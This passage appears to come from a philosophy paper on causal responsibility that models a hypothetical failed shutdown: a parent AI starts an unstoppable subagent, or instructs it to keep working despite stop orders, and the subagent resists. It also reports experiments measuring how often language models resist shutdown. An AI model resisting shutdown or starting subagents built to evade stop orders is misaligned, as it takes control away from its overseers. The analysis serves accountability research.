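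People's judgments may be less clear-cut than the table, in which the subagent is never a cause when resistance is typical, whatever the parent AI did. Halpern and Hitchcock report that Sytsma and colleagues repeated the pen experiment and included a version in which professors were allowed to take pens. In that version, Professor Smith's average rating as a cause fell from 4.05 to 3.0, while the assistant's rose from 2.51 to 3.53, although the assistant had permission in both versions. If people judge AI agents in the same way, excusing the parent AI would make them more inclined to name the subagent as a cause, even if the subagent did nothing unusual.

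### Stoppable and unstoppable subagents

If delegation is typical, the parent AI is not a cause in any column of the table. But "delegates" covers acts that designers would judge very differently. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a similar problem with a homeowner whose stuck front door opens only with a solid push. A two-valued variable for whether he gives a solid push is enough to explain whether the door opens. But if any push also sets off a burglar alarm, the modeler needs three values: no push, a normal push and a solid push.

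Delegation can have three values as well:

- D = 0 if the parent AI starts no subagent;
- D = 1 if it starts a stoppable one, which the operator can halt even if it resists;
- D = 2 if it starts an unstoppable one, which the operator can halt only if it complies.

Now F = 1 if D = 2, O = 1 and P = 1, and F = 0 otherwise. The actual world is (2, 1, 1, 1), and the parent AI could have acted differently in two ways. In (0, 1, 1, 0) it starts no subagent, and in (1, 1, 1, 0) it starts one that the operator can stop.

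Soares and colleagues proposed a rule that an AI system should start only subagents that accept correction. Starting a stoppable subagent (D = 1) comes closer to following this rule than starting an unstoppable one (D = 2), so D = 1 is more typical. The world with the stoppable subagent is therefore more normal than the actual world, and the parent AI's choice passes the filter. This default changes the parent AI from a non-cause to a cause of the same incident.

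The two verdicts are consistent because they concern different events. The first is about starting a subagent at all, and the second is about starting an unstoppable one. Someone can hold both that the parent AI was right to delegate and that the shutdown failed because of how the AI delegated.

Halpern's theorem about adding variables does not rule out this change, because the modeler has split the values of an existing variable rather than added a new one. Suppose the modeler instead added a variable K, with K = 1 if the parent AI leaves the stop command within the subagent's reach, so that F = min(D, O, P, K). Starting a subagent would still not be a cause, and leaving the command within reach would be a separate cause. But K has no clear meaning if there is no subagent, so one variable with three values is the better choice.

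The subagent's resistance is still a cause if it is atypical. Its witness world is (2, 1, 0, 0), in which the parent AI starts an unstoppable subagent that complies anyway. In the best witness world for the parent AI's choice, the subagent is stoppable but resists. Each world contains one violation, so the case now belongs in the cell where both acts are atypical. Soares and colleagues have a rule against each violation but do not say which is worse, so the two worlds cannot be ranked without a further argument.

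A modeler can still clear the parent AI, but only by arguing that starting an unstoppable subagent is more typical than either alternative. That argument is much harder to defend than the claim that AI systems often delegate.

### Resistance on instructions

So far the model has treated the subagent's resistance as independent of the parent AI. In practice, a parent AI writes instructions for the subagents it starts, and these may include a line such as "finish the job even if someone tells you to stop". Let I = 1 if the instructions say this and 0 if they do not, and suppose the subagent does as it is told:

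P = I.

D has two values again, delegation and the order are typical, and the default value of I is 0, meaning the parent AI gives no instruction. Without the instruction, the subagent would have complied and the shutdown would have succeeded. That world satisfies every equation and is more normal than the actual one, so the parent AI's instruction is a cause.

The definitions disagree about whether the resistance is a cause. Under the 2005 definition, the modeler can set I and P to 0 together, so the resistance has the same witness world and the same grade as the instruction. Under the modified definition, I has to stay at 1. The subagent would then have to receive the instruction and ignore it, which violates P = I. The resistance therefore fails the filter, and the instruction is the only cause.

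A modeler who thinks a subagent should stop when an operator orders it to, whatever its parent wrote, can make P = 0 typical regardless of the instructions. The resistance then passes the filter under the modified definition too. But the instruction is still the better cause, because its witness world contains neither the instruction nor the resistance, while the witness world for the resistance still contains the instruction.

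The equation P = I also leaves out whether the subagent would have resisted without being told. As with the second bodyguard's intentions, the modeler can represent this with a root variable R for the subagent's tendency to resist:

- R = 0 if it complies with shutdown orders whatever its instructions;
- R = 1 if it resists only when its instructions tell it to;
- R = 2 if it resists in any case.

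P is then 0, I or 1, respectively. Suppose higher values of R are less typical, P typically obeys its equation, and the modeler does not compare I with R.

| | R = 1: resists because told to | R = 2: would resist anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 definition | The instruction and the tendency are both causes, with no ranking | Both are causes, and the tendency is better |
| Modified definition | Both are causes, with no ranking | Only the tendency is a cause |

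If the subagent resists only because it was told to, the failure depends on both the instruction and the subagent's willingness to follow it. Removing either leaves the other in place, so the two witness worlds are incomparable in normality.

If the subagent would have resisted anyway, the shutdown would have failed even without the instruction. The 2005 definition still counts the instruction as a cause, because it lets the modeler set R to 1, and the instruction then makes a difference. The lightning and the match both count as causes of the forest fire for the same reason. In the witness world for the instruction, the subagent would resist if told to. In the witness world for the tendency, the subagent is obedient and is not told to resist. The second world is more normal, so the tendency is the better cause. Under the modified definition, R stays at 2, so the instruction makes no difference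 and is not a cause.

The 2005 definition especially favors the act of resisting. The modeler can undo the instruction and the tendency along with the act, so the act ranks above the instruction whether R is 1 or 2. The traditional legal rule also favors the later agent, but the reason here has nothing to do with freedom and would apply equally to a faulty switch at the same place in the chain.

### When shutdown orders are rare

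If an operator goes months without ordering a shutdown, a modeler who sets defaults by frequency would set the default value of O to 0. In the original model, the world without the order then becomes more normal than the actual world, so the operator's order counts as a cause of the failed shutdown. Oxygen became a cause in the laboratory chamber in the same way.

This does not change how the parent AI compares with the subagent, because the order is present in both of their witness worlds, but it makes the operator a rival cause to both. Where the subagent was the only cause, the operator is now a cause too, and ranking them means comparing the operator's rare act with the subagent's forbidden one. If delegation and resistance are both typical, the order is the only cause, which would put the whole failure on the operator, a verdict few investigators would accept. The obvious remedy is to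 judge the order by a prescriptive norm, since an operator who sees something going wrong is supposed to step in, however rarely that happens.

There is also a logical problem with calling the order a cause. A shutdown cannot fail unless somebody orders one, so F = 1 already implies O = 1. This breaks the rule by Halpern and Hitchcock that different variables should be logically independent. The modeler can avoid the problem by choosing a different outcome. Let W = 1 if files in the archive are still moving at the end of the day, and suppose that only a subagent would move them. Then

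W = min(D, max(1 − O, P)).

The files keep moving if there is a subagent and either nobody orders it to stop or it resists. The order is now not a cause under the 2005 or the modified definition, because the files would have kept moving without it. If orders are typical, the verdicts on the parent AI and the subagent are the same as before in all 12 settings.

But if orders are rare, the new outcome can help the subagent. Under the 2005 definition, the modeler may remove the order when testing delegation, because without an order the files still move only if there is a subagent. The modeler may not remove it when testing resistance, because without an order the files would move whether or not the subagent was willing to stop. So the witness world for resistance still contains a rare event, while the best witness world for delegation does not.

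In the original table, the subagent was the better cause when delegation was neutral and resistance was atypical. With the same defaults, the witness world for delegation now contains a program that would resist but no order, while the world for resistance contains a compliant program and a rare order. Unless the modeler compares resistance with the order, the two worlds are incomparable and the subagent no longer ranks higher. Under the modified definition, the order must stay in place in both worlds, so the subagent remains the better cause.

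### Which verdicts hold

Perhaps the most natural choice of defaults treats delegation and the shutdown order as typical and resistance as atypical. The subagent's resistance is then the only cause of the failed shutdown. The following table gives the verdict when we change one default at a time.

| Change | Is the resistance a cause? | Is anything the parent AI did a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation is neutral | Yes, the better one | Yes, the delegation |
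| Grades without the filter | Yes, the best one | Yes, but the delegation is a poorer cause |
| Delegation has three values, and stoppable is the default | Yes | Yes, the choice of an unstoppable subagent |
| Resistance follows from instructions, 2005 definition | Yes | Yes, the instruction, with the same grade |
| Resistance follows from instructions, modified definition | No, unless resisting is atypical even when instructed | Yes, the instruction |
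| Shutdown orders are rare | Yes, along with the order | No |
| The outcome is that files are still moving | Yes | No |

The subagent's resistance counts as a cause in every row but one. It fails in that row because it is no longer a root variable, and the modified definition makes it hard for any downstream event to pass the filter.

Suppose a root variable has an atypical value, and the outcome would not have occurred if that variable had taken its default value. If the modeler resets only that variable and lets the equations determine the rest, the resulting world is more normal than the actual one, as long as downstream variables typically obey their equations. The atypical choice is therefore a cause under the 2001, 2005 and modified definitions, whatever the other defaults are. This covers forbidden delegation, the choice of an unstoppable subagent, and an instruction to resist without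 which the subagent would not have resisted. The other agent's conduct can lower the grade of such a cause but cannot stop it from being one.

The verdict that the parent AI was not a cause is much less secure. It depends on the claim that everything the parent AI contributed was typical, and a coarse variable such as "delegates" can make that claim look true by leaving out how the parent AI delegated. Before accepting the claim, an investigator would need to know whether the parent AI could have started a stoppable subagent, and what its instructions were about orders to stop.

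## When resistance is common but forbidden

The verdict against the subagent depends on treating its resistance as atypical. So far, that default has come from the rule that a subagent should stop when an operator orders it to. But if models of its kind resist shutdown nine times out of ten, resistance is statistically typical even though it remains atypical by the prescriptive norm.

Halpern and Hitchcock mention a debate among experimenters about which kind of norm matters more when the two conflict, and they take no side. Their formalism has only one ordering of worlds, so the modeler has to settle the conflict before specifying it. The resistance is a cause of the failed shutdown if she ranks worlds by the rule, but the normality filter excludes it if she ranks them by frequency. She might also treat the actual world and the one where the subagent complies as incomparable, and Halpern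 and Hitchcock think incomparability is plausible when different types of normality are involved. But the filter also excludes incomparable witness worlds, so the resistance would not count as a cause, the same result as ranking by frequency.

### Typical events and a game of dice

Beckers and Vennekens (2015), in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, agree that normality affects causal judgments but object to putting both kinds of norm into one ranking and to ranking worlds without probabilities. They translate Halpern and Hitchcock's theory into a language that gives each uncertain event a probability, and count an event as typical if its probability is above 0.5. Under the filter, a typical event is then never a cause, a consequence they call "quite radical". To show that such an event was a cause, the modeler has to replace it with something less typical,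 and the resulting world fails the filter unless she can argue that some other change makes up for it.

Their example is a contest with a ten-sided die. If your first throw lands 1, you win a car. Otherwise, you get 100 more throws and win the car only if all of them land higher than 1. Your first throw lands 1 and you win.

The first throw is a cause of your winning the car, but the filter excludes it. For you to lose, the first throw must land higher than 1 and some later throw must land 1. That world is more typical than the actual one in its first throw but less typical in the later one, so the two are incomparable. The filter allows only the world where all the later throws land higher than 1, and in that world you win anyway.

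In this version the winning throw was improbable, so the problem is a missing witness world. Beckers and Vennekens create the problem about typical events by changing the rules so that any first throw under 7 wins. The winning throw then has a probability of 0.6, which makes it typical, and the filter excludes it for that reason alone.

Halpern and Hitchcock could reply that the example depends on a poor choice of variables. Beckers and Vennekens use two values for each throw, such as "under 7" and "7 or higher". If each variable had ten values instead, one for each face, all the values would be equally typical, and a world in which you throw a 9 and then a 1 would be as normal as the actual one. But the objection still applies to a weighted coin, which has only two possible outcomes. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time and you win a prize when it does, heads is the more typical value,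 and the filter implies that the toss did not cause you to win.

### A score that keeps the norms apart

Beckers and Vennekens replace the filter with a number. The score of a cause C is

P(the outcome fails to occur if C is removed) × P(C is absent).

The modeler finds the first probability, which we can call the necessity of C, by intervening to remove C. Roughly, she keeps the other chance events that the outcome needed as they actually turned out and leaves the rest to chance. Anything with a score above 0 is a cause, and a higher score means a stronger cause.

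In the original contest, the chance of winning without the lucky first throw is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so the throw's necessity is almost 1. Multiplying that by 0.9, the chance of not throwing a 1, gives a score of about 0.9. When any throw under 7 wins, the chance of not making a winning throw is only 0.4, so the score drops to about 0.4. The throw is still a cause, but a weaker one because it was less unusual.

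The score also counts every way of losing, whereas Halpern and Hitchcock's grade depends only on the most normal witness world. The most likely way to lose the original contest is to throw a 1 on the second throw, which has only a 0.09 probability. Beckers and Vennekens think it makes more sense to compare winning with all the losing sequences together.

In their system, an event can have a statistical probability, which is how often it happens, and a prescriptive probability, which is how often it should happen. The prescriptive probability doesn't affect what happens. The modeler substitutes it for the statistical one only when calculating the score, and only if there is a norm. In their version of the pen story, professors take pens with a probability of 0.7 and assistants with a probability of 0.8. By frequency alone, the professor's act scores 0.3 and the assistant's 0.2. If the rule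 lowers the professor's prescriptive probability to, say, 0.05, his act scores 0.95, and the assistant's stays at 0.2.

We can apply the score to the failed shutdown. Unsafe delegation means that the parent AI starts a subagent that the operator can halt only if the subagent complies. The shutdown would have succeeded if either the unsafe delegation or the resistance had been absent, so each has a necessity of 1.

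Suppose the prescriptive probability of unsafe delegation is 0.3. This would mean that if everyone followed the rules, a parent AI in this position would start an unstoppable subagent in three jobs out of ten, perhaps because the company allows it for harmless work. Suppose the prescriptive probability of resistance is 0.01, because a subagent may refuse an order only in rare emergencies. The scores are then

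- unsafe delegation: 1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.7;
- resistance: 1 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.99.

The subagent's resistance is the stronger cause. If the modeler instead uses a measured frequency of 0.9 for the resistance, its score falls to 1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1, and the parent AI's delegation becomes by far the stronger cause.

However, this second comparison is lopsided because it measures the parent AI against what it should do and the subagent against what it usually does. Suppose that parent AIs also break their rule by starting unstoppable subagents in 95% of such jobs. The four combinations are as follows.

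| | Resistance judged by the rule (0.99) | Resistance judged by frequency (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Delegation judged by the rule (0.7)** | Subagent | Parent AI |
| **Delegation judged by frequency (0.05)** | Subagent | Subagent |

With these numbers, the parent AI ranks higher only when the modeler applies a different kind of norm to each agent. Beckers and Vennekens's procedure doesn't allow this if both agents are subject to a rule, because it uses the prescriptive probability wherever there is one and uses frequency only for behavior that no rule covers.

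The score also works for resistance that follows from the parent AI's instructions. Under the modified definition, the filter excluded such resistance as a cause because a subagent that ignored its instructions would violate an equation. Beckers and Vennekens noticed the same problem in an abstract example and solved it by removing the event with an intervention and assessing its typicality separately. If the parent AI should instruct the subagent to resist only once in a hundred jobs, and the subagent always obeys, the instruction and the resistance both score 0.99.

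In one respect the score fits people's judgments less well than the grade does. The parent AI's score is 0.7 whether the subagent's resistance is forbidden or routine. Likewise, Anne's negligence would get the same score whether Bob was careless or malicious, although his score would exceed hers if he was malicious. But in experiments by Kominsky and colleagues, Suzy's rating fell sharply when Billy broke a rule and the outcome needed them both. Icard and colleagues' formula predicts such a fall, because it adds a term for how far the cause was sufficient to Beckers and Vennekens's score. If the operator's order is certain, the formula gives the unsafe delegation a strength of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.703 when resistance has a probability of 0.01, and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97 when it has a probability of 0.9.

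### How often models resist

A modeler who does want to use frequencies can find some in recent tests. The highest come from an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* as the most comprehensive test then available. The experimenters gave thirteen models a list of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. When they were instructed to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when it was instructed to give shutdown priority over everything else.

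Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each set of instructions. The model complied at once in 7% of runs when its instructions did not mention shutdown, in 84% when they told it to allow shutdown, and in 100% when they said that shutdown took precedence over the task. The last figure stayed at 100% even when the model was told that it would be wiped and replaced. The model also complied every time when the shutdown order came after it had finished the task.

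These percentages can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only tried to hand in its answers early. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explain the behavior better than a drive for self-preservation does. A commenter on the write-up objected that a model that keeps running to finish its task is doing exactly what people have long worried about, and that it only gives more weight to explicit instructions for now. The modeler can set a default without deciding who is right, but she has to know which instructions the subagent had.

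The newest test found much lower rates. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work and observed how seven models responded. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: bug fixes in real software, command-line tasks, and recorded sessions of developers working with an AI. They worded the requests in six ways and inserted them at ten points, for a total of 63,000 tests. In the main tests, the models could check whether a request came from the operator. The overall noncompliance rate was 0.8% for the bug fixes, 3.6% for the command-line tasks and 1.4% for the developer sessions.

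Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests in which the models had no way to verify the request. The rates by model were these:

| Model | Bug fixes | Developer sessions | Command-line tasks | Command-line tasks, no way to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 6.1% | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 1.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 29.1% |
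| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.0% |

In the shutdown example, the parent AI is a stronger cause than the subagent only if the probability of resistance is above 0.3. Only one figure in the table is that high, and it is not for verifiable orders. When orders are verifiable, the subagent is therefore the stronger cause for all seven models, whether normality is based on frequencies or on rules.

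The figures depend partly on what counts as resistance. Some responses neither stopped nor clearly continued, and Biyani and colleagues did not count these as noncompliance. If we include them, DeepSeek failed to stop in 28.5% of the command-line tests, just below the threshold.

Some refusals break no rule. The most common reason that noncompliant models gave on the command-line tasks was that the request looked suspicious, and sometimes it is. Biyani and colleagues planted fake shutdown requests in files that the models had to read. The correct response was to carry on, but Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok in 15, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. A prescriptive probability for resistance should therefore depend on whether the order is genuine and whether the subagent can tell. However, in the developer sessions, 60.8% of the noncompliant responses came after the model had confirmed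 that the order was real.

A modeler must also check that a published rate measures the behavior being modeled. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives rates of about 40% to 50% for some language models and 3.5% for the model with the lowest rate. These rates appear to concern inconsistent judgments about replacing one AI system with another, so a modeler cannot use them as the probability that a subagent will disobey an order.

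### What developers' rules require

The obvious source for the prescriptive norm is the rules that developers publish for their models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave. A model should not interfere when its legitimate principals use the authority of their role to correct, retrain or turn off an AI system. Principals are the parties whose instructions the model should act on, namely Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. If a model disagrees with an order to stop, it may object but should not resist by illegitimate means such as lying or sabotage.

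The document also gives an instance of Claude that directs subagents the role of their operator or user, so they should normally follow its instructions. But Claude may not itself undermine shutdown or help other AI systems, including copies of Claude, to do so. If a parent AI tells its subagent to keep working after a legitimate order to stop, both break this rule if the subagent obeys, and the parent breaks it just by giving the instruction. This supports treating compliance with the stop order as the subagent's default, whatever its parent wrote. The document also treats directing subagents as an ordinary part of a model's work, which supports treating delegation as typical.

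Askell and Carlsmith give no probabilities, but they distinguish degrees of resistance. Clearly and substantially undermining Anthropic's legitimate efforts to oversee a model violates a hard constraint, which the model should never do. In lesser conflicts with oversight, the model should use judgment and give safety very high priority. Beckers and Vennekens's final definition allows prescriptive probabilities of exactly 0, so a modeler could assign 0 to a violation of the hard constraint, giving that resistance the highest possible score, 1. Askell and Carlsmith give no basis for choosing between, say, 0.01 and 0.1 for a lesser violation.

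The rule also has conditions. Someone who has stolen the model, for example, is not a legitimate principal, and the model has no duty to support that person's control over it. An investigator would have to establish who gave the order before treating the resistance as forbidden.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command from OpenAI to developers to users. An overridable default is close to a default in Halpern and Hitchcock's sense because it describes what a model should do without further instructions. This difference matters for a subagent whose parent told it to keep working. If a root-level rule requires the subagent to stop, its resistance is atypical regardless of the parent's instruction. If only an overridable default requires it to stop, a valid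 instruction could make the resistance typical, and we would then examine that instruction.

If a developer's own rules set the defaults, the developer could make its models' resistance more typical, and so less of a cause, by publishing a weaker rule, without changing how the models behave. Halpern and Hitchcock require a modeler to defend her defaults, and "the developer permits it" is a poor defense if the developer is itself under investigation. A law, a customer contract or a common industry standard would be harder for one company to adjust in its own favor.

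### This model, all models or this kind of task

Rules usually state whom they apply to, but frequencies do not. The probability that a subagent resists depends on the reference class, the group of cases over which the modeler counts. Halpern and Hitchcock leave open whether an individual's behavior or that of a whole population should set the default. For a subagent running on Qwen, the tests by Biyani and colleagues offer several possibilities:

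| Reference class | Rate of resistance | Score of the resistance |
|---|---|---|
| All seven models, command-line tasks | 3.6% | 0.964 |
| Qwen, average of the three collections | 6.2% | 0.938 |
| Qwen, command-line tasks | 11.7% | 0.883 |
| Qwen, command-line tasks, order cites an emergency elsewhere | 27.5% | 0.725 |
| Qwen, command-line tasks, no way to verify the order | 47.5% | 0.525 |

The unsafe delegation scores 0.7, so the parent AI becomes the stronger cause only in the last row. With the filter, the subagent remains a cause in every row because compliance is always more frequent than resistance. But if the resistance rate rose from 49% to 51%, the filter would stop counting resistance as a cause, while the score for resistance would fall only from 0.51 to 0.49.

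The modeler has to choose a class broader than the actual case alone. Narrower classes resemble the actual case more closely, but the narrowest contains only this subagent, with these instructions, receiving this order at this moment, and its rate of resistance is 100%. Narrowing the class this far would give any event a score of 0. A lawyer for either side could argue for a slightly broader or narrower class than the one the modeler chooses.

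Broad classes have the opposite problem. Thorstad warns against generalizing from the math-problem experiment, because it was one study of one task, and clearer instructions removed most of the resistance. Biyani and colleagues tested only software work, and their tests do not show whether a model would try to keep an operator from issuing an order in the first place. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Two AI judges thought the transcripts of the bug fixes and command-line tasks were almost certainly evaluations, and were less sure about the developer sessions. None of these tasks involved reorganizing an archive. In the tests, the model doing the work also received the request directly, whereas a subagent may have to weigh it against instructions from its parent.

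Even with the right reference class, a statistical norm would give the most disobedient models the most lenient verdicts, because the more often a model resists shutdown, the less its resistance counts as a cause. People seem to judge the opposite way. In the studies by Sytsma and colleagues, participants were more inclined to call someone a cause if he habitually took pens. This is a good reason to judge the subagent by the rule, but an investigator should not ignore its record, because someone decided to use the subagent.

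### The neighbor known to be unreliable

Livengood's example of an unreliable neighbor raises the same issue. She agreed to water the flowers, but nobody expected her to do it. Halpern and Hitchcock guessed that she would be no less to blame but less of a cause, and that some of the causal responsibility would move to the homeowner who chose her. Livengood worried that people might then escape moral responsibility by building a reputation for negligence.

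Neither kind of norm alone gives quite the answer Halpern and Hitchcock do. Suppose the neighbor keeps such promises two times out of ten, and that people should keep them 99 times out of a hundred. Her failure to water the flowers has a necessity of 1, so it scores 0.99 by the rule, which ignores her reputation, and 0.2 by her habits, which ignore her promise. Halpern and Hitchcock's guess lies between the two. A modeler can judge the neighbor by her promise and add a variable for the homeowner's choice, which also departed from what a careful person would do.

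We can do the same for the subagent by adding a variable for the choice of model. Suppose the company ran the subagent on Qwen, gave it no way to verify orders, and could have used GPT-5.6-Sol instead. On the command-line tasks without verification, GPT-5.6-Sol resisted 3.7% of the time, so changing the model would have prevented the failure with probability of about 0.963. If a careful company would choose Qwen for such a job only one time in ten, the choice scores 0.963 × 0.9, or about 0.87. The resistance, at 0.99, is still the stronger cause, but the company's choice now ranks above the parent AI's unsafe delegation.

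Unlike Beckers and Vennekens's definition, this calculation uses a measured rate for the model that the company didn't choose. Their definition uses prescriptive probabilities for necessity too, so it assumes that any replacement would resist only 1% of the time, as the rule requires. The choice of Qwen would then score 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89, even if every other model on the market resisted as often as Qwen did. Halpern and Hitchcock have good reason to keep norms out of this part of the calculation, because what another model would have done is a factual question even when resistance is forbidden.

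Responsibility therefore moves to the chooser only if the chooser had a better option. If the homeowner's other neighbors were just as forgetful, asking one of them would probably not have saved the flowers. In the experiment with math problems, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all resisted at least 88% of the time when not instructed to comply, so swapping one for another would have prevented at most about one failure in eight. But clearer instructions would have prevented nearly all of o3's and GPT-5's failures. In that case, an investigation should examine the parent AI's instructions to the subagent about orders to stop.
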